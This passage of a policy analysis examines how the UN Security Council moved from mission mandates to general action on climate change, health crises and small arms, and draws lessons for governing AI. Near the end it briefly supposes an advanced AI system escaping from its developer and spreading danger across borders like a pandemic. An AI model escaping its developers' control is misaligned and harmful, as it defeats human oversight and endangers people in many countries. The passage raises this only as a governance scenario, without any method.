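In November 2025, the American draft of the Abyei mandate deleted one reference to climate change and replaced another with "environmental and seasonal factors". The African members and Guyana strongly supported keeping the old language, and several delegations pointed to the effects of severe flooding. Security Council Report says the United States did not fully restore the old language. Britain voted for the mandate but said it regretted the removal of climate provisions, according to the UK government's *UNISFA remains essential to protecting civilians in Abyei* (2025).

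According to Security Council Report, the United States replaced "climate change" with "environmental change, flooding and drought" in the South Sudan mandate of April 2026. After the vote, Colombia's delegate warned that leaving out climate change would not make it disappear in South Sudan and would weaken the mission's ability to anticipate trouble (UN, 2026).

The mission can still plan for a flooded road or for herders who move south in a drought. DIIS recommends naming such concrete risks where the term "climate change" would meet resistance. It also advises governments to protect the wording in existing mandates before they seek a thematic resolution. This advice makes sense for anyone whose main concern is the mission.

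Using "flooding" in a mandate instead of "climate change" is less helpful for carrying the subject beyond missions, because flooding is a local problem in South Sudan, while climate change involves every country. It is easy to imagine a similar bargain for AI, in which a penholder accepts "falsified recordings" on condition that the mandate does not mention AI. The mission would gain a useful task, but the Council would have no agreed language on AI to use elsewhere.

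Two of the three missions whose mandates added climate wording in 2018 have also closed, the one in Darfur in 2020 and the one in Mali in 2023. The successor to the third, in Somalia, was due to close on 31 October 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast August 2026* (2026).

The expert group has lasted better. In 2025 it met on Afghanistan, Haiti, Libya and several parts of Africa, often shortly before the Council discussed those places or renewed a mandate there. It met on South Sudan on 11 April, six days before the United States circulated the draft that removed "climate change". The group could inform the other members before they argued for the old wording, but it had no influence over what the penholder proposed.

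Its members also travelled to Nigeria in 2024 and to Chad in December 2025. Building Trust, Slovenia's website about its Council term, lists eight members on the Chad visit, none of them China, Russia or the United States. The new expert group on technology could likewise start with wide attendance and shrink to governments that already agree.

The group of Council members that promotes climate and security changes every year. Nine members promised to raise the issue throughout the Council's work in 2025. Guyana, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and South Korea then left the Council, and Denmark, Greece and Panama leave at the end of 2026. Only France and the UK will remain from the nine, so supporters have to keep recruiting newly elected members.

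### Emissions and the limits China accepts

The Council has never acted on greenhouse-gas emissions, and the vetoed draft did not propose that it should. Governments negotiate emission cuts under the climate convention and its later agreements. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The General Assembly had requested the court's opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu.

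According to the UN, the American delegate told a Council briefing on climate in November 2025 that one permanent member, evidently China, produced more than 26 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The same delegate wanted the UN to go "back to basics", so the remark was a criticism of a rival rather than a request for Council action.

At that meeting China suggested that the Council could study climate and security "on a case-by-case basis" in conflicts already on its agenda. DIIS reports that China has become more willing to acknowledge climate-related dangers, particularly when African states raise them. China, a permanent member, therefore accepts climate work in conflict zones but still opposes a general role for the Council. People who worry about confinement expect something similar for AI.

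But China and Russia had called climate change mainly a development issue from the start, years before resolution 2349, so the country clauses did not cause China's position. Without the clauses, the Council would probably have done less about climate change overall and no more about emissions.

### Small arms

Practical work on small arms (weapons that one person can carry and use, such as rifles and pistols) did come before general debate. The Council imposed arms embargoes on Somalia and Liberia in 1992, and missions of the early 1990s, including the one in Mozambique, collected weapons from former fighters. The Council did not hold its first ministerial meeting on small arms in general until September 1999, when it adopted a presidential statement.

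The first thematic resolution, resolution 2117, came another 14 years later, in September 2013. In it, the Council said that the illicit transfer, accumulation and misuse of small arms posed threats to peace and security in many regions. Fourteen members voted in favour. Russia abstained because the text lacked the restriction it wanted on transfers to non-state groups. Of the subjects compared here, small arms came closest to growing from a practical concern into a general threat.

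Between 1999 and 2013 the Council kept imposing embargoes and told missions to watch for violations, for example in the DRC and Côte d'Ivoire. But states made the general rules outside the Council. A UN conference adopted a programme of action against the illicit trade in 2001, and the General Assembly adopted an instrument on tracing weapons in 2005 and the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013. Less than six months later, the Council passed resolution 2117, a general text that relied on the Assembly's rules and urged states to consider joining the treaty.

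The Council's decisions have also reached further on small arms than on climate change. An arms embargo binds every state, so a manufacturer in a peaceful country may not lawfully sell rifles to the people it covers. In 2000, experts monitoring the sanctions against the Angolan rebel movement UNITA reported that the presidents of Burkina Faso and Togo, two countries outside the war, had helped UNITA evade the sanctions. The experts belonged to a sanctions panel, though, not a peacekeeping mission.

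Each embargo applies to a particular destination. The Council has not limited how many rifles a factory may make or who else it may supply. Long practice also did not make it easier to agree on general texts. Resolution 2220, the Council's second thematic resolution on small arms, passed in May 2015 with only the minimum nine votes. China, Russia and four elected members abstained.

### The answers compared

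The table treats HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19 separately because the Council's answers to them were so different.

| Subject | Did concern for missions come first? | Did the Council later declare a general threat? | Did it act on causes outside conflict zones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | No, a debate on Africa came first | No, only a possible risk to stability | No, mainly advice on peacekeepers' health |
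| Ebola | At about the same time, in Liberia | Yes, for the outbreak in Africa | Recommendations on travel, trade and medical aid |
| COVID-19 | No | No, only "likely to endanger" peace | No, mainly ceasefires and help in conflict zones |
| Climate change | No, ten years of general debate came first | No, Russia vetoed a draft in 2021 | No |
| Small arms | Partly, through embargoes and disarmament | Yes, in 2013, for the illicit trade | Yes, but only for embargoed destinations |

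No issue in the table began as a danger to missions, was then written into mandates, and finally led to binding general action. With HIV/AIDS and climate change, governments took up the general subject first and then used missions for the part they could agree on. AI has followed the same order so far, since the Council held its first briefing on AI in 2023 and has probably still not named it in a mandate.

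Five cases are too few to rule out that an issue could grow from mission mandates into a general threat. Small arms did so in part, and resolution 1983 shows that the Council can broaden an issue it first treated narrowly. But the Council did not start from peacekeeping when it made binding general law on terrorism in resolution 1373 and on weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540.

### Where AI differs

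AI may move through the Council faster than climate change did. Climate change got an expert group 13 years after its first debate, while the technology group met a little over three years after the first AI briefing. Earlier meetings on digital technology had prepared the way. Umayam and Niederberger trace those meetings to an informal one that Spain and Senegal held in November 2016.

AI also has broader sponsorship among the permanent members than climate does. Only France and the UK support the Council's work on climate, whereas every permanent member except Russia has convened a meeting that dealt with AI. This sponsorship may not last, as the American change of position since 2024 shows. The United States led the Council's meeting on AIDS in 2000 and is now removing climate language from mandates.

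The speed of the technology is a bigger problem than the speed of diplomacy. Security Council Report describes a growing gap between technological change and the Council's adaptation to it. Advice from 2000 on preventing HIV was still largely sound in 2011 because the virus spread in the same ways. A mandate clause describing the voice-cloning tools of 2026 might be out of date by its second renewal. Drafters can avoid this with general wording such as "falsified information".

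A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most advanced AI systems, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases and companies in dozens of countries make small arms. An agreement on these AI systems would therefore need to bind far fewer actors than a climate treaty. If both governments wanted one, the Council could quickly extend it to other states, but if either objected, it could use its veto to protect its own companies, which the targets of most arms embargoes could not do. Downloadable models also reduce the advantage of having few producers.

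The most important difference is that AI may cause serious harm without a conflict. Ebola is an encouraging precedent because the Council found a threat to the peace where no one was fighting, but the affected countries had recent wars or fragile governments and wanted help. An advanced system that escaped from a company in California would be more like COVID-19. The danger would cross borders at once, and permanent members would argue about blame. The Council took more than three months to agree on a text about the pandemic, and governments might have only days to respond to an escaped system.

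A government that wants the Council to speak before such an emergency could borrow from resolution 1308. In 2000, when the worst effects on security were still uncertain, all 15 members accepted a sentence about a danger that might grow "if unchecked". A similar sentence about AI would create no duties and would not be an Article 39 determination, but it would give drafters agreed language about a future danger before any peacekeeping mission had reported it.
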